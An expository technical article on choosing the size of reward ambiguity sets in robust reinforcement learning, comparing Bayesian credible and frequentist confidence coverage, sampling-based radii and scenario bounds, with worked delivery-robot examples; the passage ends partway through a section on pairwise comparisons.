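# How large should a reward ambiguity set be? Credible levels, coverage and tightness

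## What is a reward ambiguity set, and what does its size decide?

In reinforcement learning, a designer gives an artificial agent a reward function, a rule that scores situations with numbers, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. Designers seldom manage to write down exactly what they want, so an agent that takes the function literally can score well and still do the wrong thing. A more cautious agent considers a reward ambiguity set, a collection of reward functions that are each a plausible reading of what the designer meant, and picks the behaviour with the highest worst-case score across the set. The approach comes from robust optimization, a branch of applied mathematics in which a planner guards against the worst value an uncertain quantity might take.

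The agent's behavior then depends on how many reward functions the set admits. In *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, a slide deck on the related problem of uncertain dynamics, Russel and Petrik note that a set that is too small is not robust and one that is too large is very conservative. When the rewards are uncertain, too small a set can leave the agent pursuing something nobody asked for, while too large a set contains, for every useful action, some reward function that rates it badly.

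### Policies, features and returns

The usual model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has states, actions, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. It also has a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ < 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy assigns each state either an action or a probability distribution over actions. A policy's return is the expected discounted sum of its rewards.

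Much of the literature assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features. Let φ(s) be a list of d measurable properties of state s, such as whether the robot stands on grass or has reached its target, and let θ be a list of d weights. The reward in state s is then θ·φ(s), and the weights come out of the expectation:

return = E[Σ γᵗ θ·φ(sₜ)] = θ·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = u·θ

The vector u holds the policy's feature counts, the expected discounted total of each feature. It depends on the policy and the environment, while θ depends only on what the designer wants. An agent that knows its environment can therefore compute u exactly and is uncertain only about θ. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, argue that the linear form is not very restrictive, because the features can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the state.

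Uncertain rewards are easier to handle in this respect than uncertain transition probabilities, the subject of most work on ambiguity sets. The return is linear in θ however long the task runs, whereas errors in transition probabilities accumulate from step to step.

### Why the designer's word is only evidence

Delage and Mannor, in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, observe that people estimate the parameters of a Markov decision process from data, learn them from experience or design them by hand, so actual performance often differs from what the designer expected. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) explains why this also happens with hand-written rewards, even though the designer has stated them directly. In its example, a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly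 and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward function works when she tests it on maps of dirt and grass, but the deployed robot then meets lava, which she never thought about.

On Alice's test maps, a reward function with a huge penalty for lava produces the same behaviour as one with no lava penalty, so the function she wrote is good evidence about grass but no evidence about lava. The paper models the probability that a designer writes down a given reward function as growing exponentially with the true return of the behaviour that function produces in the training environment, with a parameter β for the designer's competence. Combined with a prior, this model gives a posterior distribution over the true weights, which is wider where the training environment did not test Alice's choices. The posterior only covers weights for features that the agent has. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede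 that if the robot represented terrain by raw colour values, probably no weighting would come close to the true reward, and then no set of weightings would help, however large.

Demonstrations leave a similar gap because, as Brown and colleagues note, infinitely many reward functions are usually consistent with the same demonstrations. Comparisons, in which a person says which of two outcomes is better, are noisy as well. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and written rewards as choices from a set of options, where the probability that the person picks an option rises exponentially with its reward. For comparisons, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) bounds the error of the standard maximum-likelihood estimate of θ. With n comparisons, the bound shrinks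 in proportion to 1/√n, so some error can remain at any finite n.

The agent ends up with a best guess μ for the weights and a covariance matrix Σ for the uncertainty around it. These are the posterior mean and covariance in a Bayesian analysis, or an estimate and the covariance of its sampling error in a frequentist one. The guarantees differ, but the geometry of the worst case is the same.

### Planning for the worst member

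Write Θ for the ambiguity set. The agent solves

max over policies π of ( min over θ in Θ of u_π·θ )

A policy's worst-case value is the inner minimum, its lowest value under any reward function in the ambiguity set Θ. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value.

Researchers have defined Θ in several ways. *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) uses the polytope (a region with flat faces) of all weights consistent with an expert's guidance. It solves the problem in the space of feature counts, then converts the answer back into a policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a finite sample of weights from their posterior and plan for the worst one drawn. They compare an opponent that must choose a single θ for the whole trajectory with a stronger one that may switch θ at every time step. Planning against the stronger opponent makes the agent more cautious,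 and it was also more reliable in their tests. They suspect this is because of their sampling. With switching, each type of terrain only has to get a low reward under some sampled θ, whereas without switching, all of them have to get low rewards under the same θ.

Θ needs some limit. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives a small example in which the set contains every reward function that fits the expert's behaviour, with no bound on magnitude. For each policy, some reward function in the set makes the objective diverge, so all policies tie and the criterion cannot choose between them.

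The most convenient bounded shape is an ellipsoid around μ. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds one from comparisons and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) from demonstrations. An ellipsoid of radius r contains the weights

θ = μ + Σ^½ z, for every vector z of length at most r,

where Σ^½ is the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ. The return of a policy with feature counts u is then u·μ + (Σ^½u)·z. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the inner product of two vectors is never lower than minus the product of their lengths, and it reaches that floor when they point in opposite directions. The length of Σ^½u is √(uᵀΣu), so

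worst-case value = u·μ − r√(uᵀΣu),

and the opponent attains it with θ = μ − rΣu/√(uᵀΣu). *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs the same derivation for uncertain action values in place of reward weights.

Since uᵀΣu is the variance of u·θ, the worst-case value is the mean return minus r standard deviations of the return. The radius r therefore sets how heavily uncertainty is penalized. The worst θ also changes with the policy, because it lowers the weights on features that the policy relies on and that the evidence leaves uncertain.

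### Three policies and one radius

Suppose a delivery robot's reward has two features. The first counts deliveries, each agreed to be worth 1. The second counts hours spent on a type of ground the designer never considered, and its weight is uncertain, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The robot can follow policy A, which takes the short route across this ground, follow policy B, which mostly avoids it, or do nothing.

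| Policy | Feature counts | Mean return | Standard deviation | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 4) | 10 | 4 | 10 − 4r |
| B | (7, 1) | 7 | 1 | 7 − r |
| Do nothing | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At r = 0 the agent ignores its uncertainty and picks A. At r = 1, A and B both have a value of 6. The agent prefers B when r is between 1 and 7, and does nothing when r is above 7. Tossing a coin between A and B would not help, because the same uncertain weight can lower the value of both.

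At r = 0.5 the agent chooses A and calculates its worst-case value as 8. If the posterior is Gaussian, the true return has a 31% chance of being lower. At r = 8 the agent refuses B, giving up 7 units of expected return to avoid a loss with a probability of about one in a trillion under the same posterior.

An agent that ignores uncertainty about the reward can do badly even with plenty of data. Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which an agent that trusts the estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons it has. If the agent instead maximises the worst-case value over an ellipsoid around the estimate, its loss shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, provided that the comparisons include enough of the actions a good policy would take. The drawback of planning for the worst case is that a robot avoids unfamiliar ground even though it is as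 likely to be good as bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot using their method would avoid an unknown pot of gold as well as unknown lava.

The switch to inaction at r = 7 depends on the convention that doing nothing scores exactly zero under every reward function. Adding a constant vector to all feature counts doesn't change the choice of an agent that maximises expected return, but it can change the choice of a max-min agent. If every policy is measured relative to B, then B's worst-case value is 0 at every radius, A's is 3 − 3r, and that of doing nothing is −7 − r. The agent still chooses A below r = 1, but it chooses B at every radius above that, so the robot never stops working. As the set grows, the agent retreats to whatever its designers chose as the reference, so a radius doesn't determine behaviour until that reference is fixed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues,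 who raise the problem in an appendix, tried the initial state, the average features of the training environment and a normalising constant as reference points. The training average performed best, which they attribute to the similarity between their training and test maps.

### Value at risk

One can also assess a policy's likely return directly, without an ambiguity set. The value at risk (VaR) of a policy at miscoverage level ε is the largest number y such that its return is at least y with posterior probability 1 − ε. Here ε is the probability with which the guarantee may fail, for example 5%. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) uses α for this allowed failure probability, whereas Brown and colleagues use α for the probability of success.

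Delage and Mannor derived the VaR for Gaussian rewards in a later paper, and Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023) restate it in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*. It is the mean return minus a normal quantile times the standard deviation, which is the ellipsoid formula with the quantile as r. At ε = 5% the quantile is 1.645, so A has a VaR of 3.42, B of 5.36 and inaction of 0, and the robot should take B. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), optimising VaR is NP-hard for general reward distributions, meaning that nobody knows an efficient algorithm for all cases, but Gaussian uncertainty gives a second-order cone program, which standard software solves quickly. Ambiguity sets are attractive partly because they replace the hard problem with an easier one that bounds it from below.

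### Covering the reward and guaranteeing the return

A designer who reads that a set is "95% safe" may take this in two ways. Coverage is the promise that the set contains the true weights θ*:

P(θ* ∈ Θ) ≥ 1 − ε

The return guarantee is the promise that the chosen policy, with feature counts u, truly earns at least its worst-case value:

P(u·θ* ≥ min over θ in Θ of u·θ) ≥ 1 − ε

Coverage implies the return guarantee. If θ* lies in Θ, it is one of the candidates in the minimum, so the true return cannot be lower than that minimum. This reasoning does not depend on the policy, so the guarantee holds for all policies at once, including one that the agent chooses after inspecting the set.

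The converse fails, because a set can give the return guarantee without covering the true reward. In the delivery robot example, let Θ contain a single reward function, the one that gives the new ground a weight of −1.645. Under a continuous posterior, the probability that this is exactly the true reward is zero, so Θ has zero coverage. But B's value under this reward is 5.36, and B's true return is at least 5.36 with probability 95%, so the return guarantee holds. To cover the unknown weight with 95% probability, the robot would need an interval of radius 1.96, which lowers B's worst-case value to 5.04. In half of the cases this interval excludes, the ground is better than expected, which cannot push B's return below the guaranteed value. The difference is small with one uncertain weight and grows with the number of uncertain features.

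A set tailored to one policy may be useless for another. For example, a policy can have feature counts (7, −1) if counts are measured against a reference, and this policy gains when the new ground is bad. Its value under the one-point set is 8.645, but its true return has only a 5% probability of reaching that figure. Requiring the lower bound to hold in every direction at once gives coverage. If Θ is closed and convex, and u·θ* is at least the minimum of u·θ over Θ for every vector u, then θ* must lie in Θ, since otherwise some plane would separate the two.

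Petrik and Russell (2019) make this case for uncertain transition probabilities in *Beyond Confidence Regions*. They argue that covering the true model guarantees a lower bound on return for every policy and every value function, but the agent needs one only for the policy it will run. They tested this on a single decision leading to five states of known value, with 200 simulated datasets and a 95% confidence target. Lower bounds from Bayesian credible sets, which hold a stated share of the posterior, never exceeded the true return. Lower bounds from sets fitted to the state values exceeded it about 5% of the time, which is the failure rate the target allows. In longer tasks even the fitted sets never failed, which suggests they were still larger than necessary.

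Lobo and colleagues measure this loss in an example where one action leads to three outcomes with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The bad outcome has a posterior probability of about 4%, and the mean return is 0.19. With an allowed failure probability of 20%, the value at risk is 0.17, but the worst case over a credible set at the same level is 0.025. In this example the rewards are known and the probabilities are uncertain. The same comparison applies to uncertain rewards, because the return of a single decision is still an inner product of a known vector and an uncertain one, like u·θ.

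## What do "95% credible" and "95% confident" each promise?

The coverage condition P(θ* ∈ Θ) ≥ 1 − ε leaves open what is random. Let D be the evidence an agent has about its reward, such as a written reward function or a batch of comparisons, and let Θ(D) be the set it builds from that evidence. A 95% credible region satisfies

P(θ* ∈ Θ(D) | D) ≥ 0.95 for every D,

while a 95% confidence set satisfies

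P(θ* ∈ Θ(D) | θ*) ≥ 0.95 for every θ*.

A "95% credible" statement treats the evidence as fixed and the true reward as uncertain, with probabilities from the posterior. A "95% confident" statement treats the true reward as fixed, with probabilities over all the evidence that the designer might have produced. Only the credible statement needs a prior, but both rely on a model of how people produce evidence about what they want and can fail if that model is wrong.

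Petrik and Russell prove the return guarantee in both forms for uncertain transition probabilities. The two theorems look almost identical, but the one for sets based on Hoeffding's inequality (a bound on how far an average strays from its expected value) conditions on the true transition probabilities, while the one for Bayesian sets conditions on the dataset.

### A robot with many designers

Gupta's *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* explains the difference with an inventory manager who stocks many products, each with its own unknown demand and sales history. Suppose instead that a company sells a robot to many designers, each of whom wants a somewhat different reward. Each designer gives the robot some evidence, and the robot uses it to build a 95% set.

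To check the frequentist guarantee, the company would gather the designers who want the same reward θ*. Their evidence differs because people are inconsistent and make mistakes, so their robots build different sets. On average, at least 95% of these sets contain θ*. This is true for every such group, even one with very strange preferences.

To check the Bayesian guarantee, the company would gather the designers who gave exactly the same evidence. Their robots all built the same set, but the designers do not all want the same thing. If the company's prior matches the mix of people who buy its robots, about 95% or more of these designers want a reward inside the set.

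Gupta concedes that few real products share the same demand or the same data, and the same is true of designers. The company could more easily check the average over all its customers. Either guarantee implies that at least 95% of all robots have a set containing the right reward, although the Bayesian one again needs an accurate prior. Conformal prediction aims for this kind of average without a prior. The Bayesian and frequentist guarantees differ in which designers' robots get sets that miss the right reward.

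Gupta defines both guarantees for decisions, and the frequentist definition is more demanding in another way. It requires that, with probability 1 − ε over datasets, every decision that is safe for all rewards in the set is also safe under the true reward. The posterior definition requires only that each such decision is safe with probability 1 − ε, so different decisions can fail under different rewards. For closed convex sets and linear functions such as the return u·θ, the frequentist definition again amounts to coverage. The posterior definition also allows sets with less coverage, as long as the agent chooses its policy using only the same data.

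### One weight and one observation

A single uncertain weight is enough to show how far the two kinds of coverage can diverge. Suppose the delivery robot starts with a normal prior for the weight θ of the unfamiliar ground, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The designer then gives one rating y, which equals θ plus normal noise e with variance 1. The prior and the rating are equally informative, so the posterior mean lies halfway between 0 and y, and the posterior variance is 1/2. The 95% credible interval is

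y/2 ± 1.96/√2 = y/2 ± 1.39.

A frequentist could ignore the prior and use y ± 1.96, which contains the true weight in 95% of repetitions whatever that weight is.

To find the frequentist coverage of the credible interval, hold θ fixed and let the noise vary. The true weight lies (θ − e)/2 away from the centre of the interval, so the interval contains it whenever θ − e is between −2.77 and 2.77. The probability of this depends on θ:

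| True weight θ | Coverage of the credible interval | Coverage of y ± 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 95% |
| 1 | 96% | 95% |
| 2 | 78% | 95% |
| 3 | 41% | 95% |
| 4 | 11% | 95% |

If θ also varies according to the prior, then θ − e is normal with variance 2, and it falls between −2.77 and 2.77 with probability 95%. The credible interval therefore has 95% coverage on average. About 74% of designers have a weight between −1.13 and 1.13, and they get at least 95% coverage. The other 26% get less, and coverage falls as a designer's weight moves further from the prior mean. Under this prior, only about one designer in 370 has a weight of 3 or more in either direction, so the low coverage there hardly affects the average.

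For an agent that plans for the worst case, the direction of the error also matters. Policy B, which makes seven deliveries and spends one hour on the unfamiliar ground, has a worst-case value of 7 + y/2 − 1.39. If the true weight is 3, the credible interval usually lies too low, and the robot almost never overestimates B's return. If the true weight is −3, B's true return is 4, and the worst-case value exceeds 4 for 59% of possible ratings. The designer therefore loses her return guarantee when she dislikes the new ground far more than the prior predicts. Similarly, in drug trials, an informative prior can raise or lower the false-positive rate depending on its direction, according to *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting*.

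Frequentist intervals have the opposite weakness. If the rating is y = 4, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.04 to 5.96. But someone who accepts the prior now believes the weight is normal with mean 2 and variance 1/2, so for them the probability that the interval contains the weight is only 48%.

### When the two kinds of set agree

The two kinds of coverage get closer as evidence accumulates. *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters* (Freedman, 1999) gives the general form of the calculation above. With prior variance τ² and noise variance σ², the posterior mean is wy, where w = τ²/(σ² + τ²), and the posterior variance is v = wσ². For a fixed θ, the gap between θ and the posterior mean, measured in posterior standard deviations, is normal over repeated data, with mean (1 − w)θ/√v and variance w. The credible interval would have exactly 95% coverage if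 this mean were 0 and this variance were 1.

The average of n ratings from the same designer has noise variance 1/n. The gap then has mean θ/√(n + 1) and variance n/(n + 1), which approach 0 and 1 respectively as n grows. For a designer whose weight is 3, coverage rises from 41% with one rating to 86% with ten and 94% with a hundred.

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem extends this to other models. As the data grow, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on an efficient estimate, such as the maximum-likelihood one. Its covariance is the inverse of the Fisher information, which measures how much the data reveal about each parameter. Over repeated datasets, the estimate varies around the true parameter with the same covariance. A 95% credible region therefore has frequentist coverage of about 95%, and a 95% confidence set has posterior probability of about 95%.

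The classical theorem assumes that the model is correct and smooth, that its number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow, and that the true parameter is not on the boundary of the possible values. The prior must also have a continuous, positive density at the true parameter. If the designer dislikes the new ground but the robot's prior rules out negative weights for it, the posterior will rule them out too, however many ratings the robot receives.

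Even when the prior allows the true weight, the prior's influence may fade slowly as data accumulate. Yano and Kato (2018), in *On frequentist coverage errors of Bayesian credible sets in moderately high dimensions*, bound the coverage error of box-shaped credible sets in linear regression. One term in their bound measures how much the prior density varies near the true parameter. The standard normal density varies by 12% within half a unit of 0, but by 95% within half a unit of 3. If a designer's true weight is unusual, the prior therefore pulls the posterior towards ordinary values until the data narrow it to a region where the prior is nearly flat.

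Another condition is that the data must carry information about every parameter, and data about rewards often don't. In the example of Alice and the lava, what she writes for maps of dirt and grass doesn't depend on how she feels about lava. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the 95% credible interval for the lava weight stays the same however many such maps she tests. With a standard normal prior, the interval is always −1.96 to 1.96, so its frequentist coverage is 100% if her true weight is −1 and 0% if it is −3.

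A confidence set cannot fix this problem. The evidence looks the same whatever the lava weight is, so the set must contain each possible weight with probability at least 95%. It is therefore unbounded at least 95% of the time. If it is unbounded towards negative weights, a worst-case planner will reject any route that touches lava, however large the benefit. The designer can rely on a prior for lava, assume a limit on how bad it could be, or collect evidence about it.

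### When there are many weights

Freedman warns that the prior loses its influence only when the sample is large relative to the number of parameters. Suppose the robot has 100 uncertain weights, each with a standard normal prior and one rating, and uses a ball around the posterior mean that has 95% posterior probability. If every true weight is 1.5 in size, coverage is below 1%, whereas it would be 90% with only one such weight. Ten ratings per weight raise coverage to about 80% for the hundred weights and 94% for the single weight.

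Each of these weights is unremarkable by itself, since the prior assigns a 13% probability to a weight being above 1.5 or below −1.5. But the prior treats the weights as independent, so it assigns almost no probability to all of them being this large. Someone setting the prior might easily underestimate the typical size of a designer's weights by a third. If designers' weights actually have a standard deviation of 1.5, the average coverage after one rating per weight is 88% with a single weight and about 4% with a hundred.

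With infinitely many weights, the two kinds of coverage can differ even when the prior is right. Freedman analyses a sequence of weights, each measured with noise of variance 1/n. The weights have normal priors whose variances fall as a power of the weight's position, for example 1/i² for the i-th weight. For almost every sequence drawn from this prior, as n grows, the squared distance between the true weights and the posterior mean repeatedly rises many standard deviations above its expected value under the posterior and falls many below it. For such a sequence, the coverage of a 95% credible ball comes close to 0% at some sample sizes and close to 100% at others, although its average over the prior is 95% at every sample size.

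Freedman adds that most of these difficulties already appear with √n weights, which is only 100 weights for n = 10,000. The prior variance of the hundredth weight is 1/10,000, the same as the variance of the noise, so for that weight the prior counts as much as all the data, as it did in the example with one rating.

In *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem*, Katsevich (2023) proves that for a broad class of models, the posterior approaches a normal distribution when the number of observations n is much larger than d², where d is the number of parameters. Earlier proofs needed n to be much larger than d³. For 100 parameters, d² is 10,000 and d³ is a million. The result covers logistic regression, the usual model for pairwise comparisons of rewards. If the features being compared are normally distributed, the condition on n has no further dependence on d.

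These rates don't show how many comparisons a particular robot needs. Katsevich also gives an explicit bound on the error from one step of the proof, which approximates the posterior by a normal distribution around its peak. This changes the probability of any set by at most δd/√(2n), plus a negligible term, where δ depends on how quickly the curvature of the log-posterior changes. With δ = 1 and ten weights, the bound is 5 percentage points at 20,000 comparisons. The true error may be much smaller, but a designer with a few hundred comparisons cannot use the theorem to show that her credible region has 95% coverage.

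The shape of the region also matters. Freedman found that the two kinds of coverage agree again in the example with prior variances 1/i² if the distance gives sufficiently little weight to errors far along the sequence. Castillo and Nickl, in *Nonparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorems in Gaussian white noise* (2012), use this idea to construct credible sets for an unknown function whose frequentist coverage approaches 95%. *Adaptive Bernstein-von Mises theorems in Gaussian white noise* (2014) compares several such shapes and finds that they work in cases where ordinary balls behave badly. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) proposes enlarging the credible sets instead. None of these results is about rewards, but they are most relevant when a reward function is too flexible to describe with a short list of weights. In that case, the obvious choice of a credible ball around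 the best guess may be a poor one.

### One designer, one reward

Most designers care about one system. Their intent is not a draw from a population, and nobody will draw it again.

The argument for the Bayesian guarantee is that the robot has to act on the evidence such a designer actually gave, so what she might have said on another day no longer matters. A procedure can meet a frequentist guarantee without using her evidence at all. For example, one that returns the set of all possible rewards with probability 95%, and the empty set otherwise, has exactly 95% coverage for every designer. Sensible confidence sets are much better, but they can still be unconvincing for the evidence at hand, like the interval from 2.04 to 5.96 above.

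In Gupta's portfolio experiments, a prior that strongly favoured the wrong distribution gave Bayesian sets poor frequentist performance when data were scarce. However, the prior had to be very strong before sets based on confidence regions became the better choice, and its effect shrank as the data grew. The uncertain quantities were the probabilities of market outcomes, and every month of returns gives information about them. A prior about the reward for lava can keep its full influence however much data arrives, because the data may never involve lava.

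The argument for the frequentist guarantee also starts from the fact that the intent is fixed. If Alice's true lava weight is −3, it does not help her that the robot's set would have been right for most other people. She probably did not choose the prior, and she may have no way of knowing that her preferences are unusual under it. Robust planning is meant for cases where the designer's wishes differ from what the agent would guess, and in the worked example the credible interval has the least coverage in those cases. The frequentist guarantee also requires only that her evidence could have come out differently, not that her intent be redrawn.

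How natural it is to imagine repeated datasets depends on the evidence. It is easy for comparisons, because people sometimes change their answer when they compare the same two outcomes twice. But a designer who writes down a reward function would probably write the same one again. In that case, the probability in the frequentist guarantee describes the model of how she chooses more than anything she would do, and a prior over her intents may be no more artificial.

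For a single designer, the Bayesian guarantee comes closer to answering her question: how likely is the robot to be wrong about her intent, given what she has told it? Where her evidence doesn't settle the reward weights, the answer is only as good as the prior. Freedman advises anyone who wants frequentist coverage in a problem with infinitely many parameters to compute it, which is also sensible for a reward with many weights. The designer can choose a few intents that would be harmful to get wrong, such as a strong aversion to something her tests never included, and calculate how often the robot's credible region would contain each one.

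## How is the radius computed from the evidence about the reward?

An ellipsoidal set needs a centre μ, a covariance matrix Σ and a radius r. An agent with a posterior can find all three by simulation. Petrik and Russell give a recipe for uncertain transition probabilities, and it works equally well for reward weights:

1. Draw m weight vectors from the posterior.
2. Compute their mean μ and covariance Σ.
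3. For each sample θ, compute its distance from μ in posterior standard deviations, √((θ − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(θ − μ)).
4. Sort the distances and take the one at position (1 − ε)m, rounded up, as the radius r.

With 1,000 samples and ε = 5%, r is the 950th smallest distance. The original method measures distance as the sum of absolute differences between probabilities. *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2019) extends the method to weighted distances.

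The radius is easier to compute for rewards than for transition probabilities. The same reward weights apply in every state and action, so the agent computes a single radius at the full ε. For transition probabilities, Petrik and Russell need a separate set for every state and action, and they divide ε among the sets so that all of them contain the true probabilities at once. In their model of a managed population, with 20 states, 2 actions and a 90% target, each of the 40 sets can have at most a 0.25% chance of missing.

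Petrik and Russell assume enough samples to make the sampling error negligible. If the centre and covariance are fixed beforehand, a ball whose radius is the k-th smallest of m sampled distances contains, on average, k/(m + 1) of the posterior probability. With 1,000 samples, the 950th smallest distance gives an average of 94.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points across batches of samples. With 100 samples, the 95th smallest distance gives 94.1%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Samples tend to lie closer to their own mean than a new draw would, so estimating μ and Σ from one batch and the distances from another is safer.

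### When the posterior is normal, and when it is not

If the posterior is normal, the agent can skip the simulation, because the squared distance in step 3 has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. The radius r is the square root of that distribution's 1 − ε quantile. At ε = 5%, r is 1.96 for one weight, 2.45 for two and 4.28 for ten.

Some algorithms use a simpler formula from a theoretical bound. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh, 2024) describes an algorithm that sets r = √(5d ln(1/ε)) for normal posteriors. At ε = 0.05, the radius is 3.87 for one weight, 5.47 for two and 12.24 for ten. These values are two to three times the radius that the chi-squared quantile requires.

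Posteriors over rewards are often far from normal. Suppose the delivery robot thinks the unfamiliar ground is probably harmless, with a weight of 0, but gives a 6% probability to a weight of −5. The mean is −0.3, and the sorted distances produce an interval from −5 to 4.4. Policy A, with ten deliveries and four hours on this ground, has a worst-case value of −10, and policy B, with seven deliveries and one hour, has 2, so the robot picks B. If the probability of harm is 4% instead, the interval shrinks to between −0.4 and 0, and the robot picks A with a worst-case value of 8.4. A harmful weight drops out of the set once its probability falls below ε, however bad it is. The interval from the normal formula does not jump this way. But at 6% it ends at −2.6 and leaves out the harmful weight, so its coverage is 94%.

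The choice of distance also affects which rewards the set contains, even when the radius is the same. In the original example, each delivery is worth exactly 1 and the weight of the ground has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The posterior samples differ only in the weight of the ground, so Euclidean distance gives the same radius, 1.96, as distance in standard deviations. Both sets hold 95% of the posterior, but the Euclidean ball also contains rewards that penalise deliveries, which the posterior rules out. Including them lowers the worst-case value of B from 5.04 to −6.86, so the robot does nothing.

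### The worst of a finite list

An agent can also use the posterior samples θ₁, …, θₘ as the ambiguity set instead of an ellipsoid, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do for inverse reward design. If the agent may randomise, planning for the worst sample is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The agent maximises t subject to u·θᵢ ≥ t for every sample, where u ranges over the feature counts it can achieve.

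The paper doesn't say what confidence level a given number of samples provides, but we can derive one by counting. Suppose we choose a policy before drawing the m samples, and that the true reward θ* is exchangeable with them, meaning that all orderings of the m + 1 reward functions are equally likely. This holds if the posterior is right, because θ* is then one more draw from it. The policy's true return is then equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 returns, so it falls below all the others with probability 1/(m + 1), or less if ties are possible.

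| Samples | Probability that the true return is below the worst sampled return |
|---|---|
| 5 | 17% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |

The same rule applies to an ensemble of reward models, in which developers train several models to predict human judgments and score each output by the lowest prediction. With five models, the true reward has a 17% chance of falling below the lowest prediction, provided that it is exchangeable with the predictions. This assumption is doubtful for models that share training data and therefore errors.

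These percentages are averages over possible lists. One list of 19 samples may happen to contain no bad rewards, and there is a 14% chance that its true failure probability is above 10%. An agent needs 59 samples to be 95% sure that the failure probability is at most 5%, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 5%.

Like the one-point set for policy B, the list gives a return guarantee without coverage. Filling in the space between the samples leaves every worst-case value unchanged and adds little coverage. In their harder experiments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use 50 features to describe terrain, and in 50 dimensions the region spanned by 50 or fewer points has no volume.

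Their more cautious planner, which takes the minimum separately at each time step, keeps the guarantee. A sum of minima is never higher than the minimum of the sums, so the failure probability for a fixed policy is still at most 1/(m + 1). The planner also makes better use of a short list of samples. If each of ten unfamiliar terrains independently has a negative weight in half of the samples, only one sample in 1,024 makes all ten negative, but a list of 19 samples almost certainly contains at least one negative weight for each terrain.

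### Planning against the same samples

The 1/(m + 1) rule holds only if the policy is chosen before the samples are drawn, but a worst-case planner uses the samples to choose its policy. It favours policies for which the sampled rewards happen to include no bad one, so the true return falls below the worst-case value more often than once in m + 1 times.

How much this matters depends on the available policies. It makes no difference for the delivery robot, because policies A and B both lose when the same weight is low. Each falls short exactly when the true weight is below all 19 samples, so the failure probability stays at 5% whichever one the robot picks.

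Now suppose the robot has ten routes with equal deliveries, and each route spends one hour on its own type of unfamiliar ground. The ten weights have independent standard normal posteriors. The robot draws 19 samples of the weights and takes the route with the best worst case. For any given route, the chance that the true reward is below the sampled worst case is 5%. For the chosen route it is 14%, because the robot picks the route whose lowest sample happened to be highest.

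The scenario approach, for which Petrik and colleagues cite Calafiore and Campi (2005) among others, replaces an uncertain constraint with a finite number of sampled ones and asks how often the solution violates a new draw. For the linear program above, the argument goes as follows:

1. Put the true reward θ* into the list with the m samples, and solve the program for all m + 1.
2. The plan made from the m samples alone breaks its promise under θ* exactly when removing θ* from the longer list would change the solution.
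3. A linear program with d + 1 variables has at most d + 1 constraints whose individual removal changes the solution. The variables here are the d feature counts and t.
4. All m + 1 rewards are equally likely to be among these constraints, so

P(true return < promised worst-case value) ≤ (d + 1)/(m + 1).

To guarantee an average failure rate of at most 5%, the agent therefore needs 20(d + 1) − 1 samples, which is 39 for one uncertain weight, 219 for ten and 1,019 for fifty. The bound covers the worst case, so actual failure rates can be much lower. With ten weights and 19 samples the bound is 55%, but the robot with ten routes failed 14% of the time. For an ensemble of five reward models, the bound is (d + 1)/6. With five or more uncertain weights, this is at least 100% and guarantees nothing. Developers who train a large neural network against five reward models can't rely on the 17% figure,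 even if the models' errors are independent.

One remedy is to draw a second list of samples after choosing the policy. Because the policy doesn't depend on the new samples, its lowest return among 19 of them is a valid guarantee at 5%. This guarantee will usually be lower than the value the planner computed from the first list. Drawing the second list takes little computation for an agent that can sample from a posterior, but a lot for one that would have to train new reward models.

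Petrik and colleagues note that the number of samples needed grows quickly with the number of features and the required confidence, and that sampling gives no formula for how the result depends on the problem. If the agent uses a quantile of the sampled outcomes instead of the worst one, it loses less return, but it must also decide which samples to ignore. For their objective, which compares a policy with the best action available, this requires solving a mixed-integer program when policies may be randomised, which can be very slow.

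### An ellipsoid from pairwise comparisons

Without a prior, the agent has to build its set from a model of the evidence. For comparisons, Zhu and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers option 1 to option 0 depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(1 preferred to 0) = 1/(1 + exp(−θ·x)), where x = φ₁ − φ₀

and φ₁ and φ₀ are the options' features. If the rewards are equal, the person picks either option half the time. If option 1 is better by one unit, she picks it 73% of the time, and if it is better by three units, 95% of the time. The maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ is the weight vector under which the observed choices are most probable.

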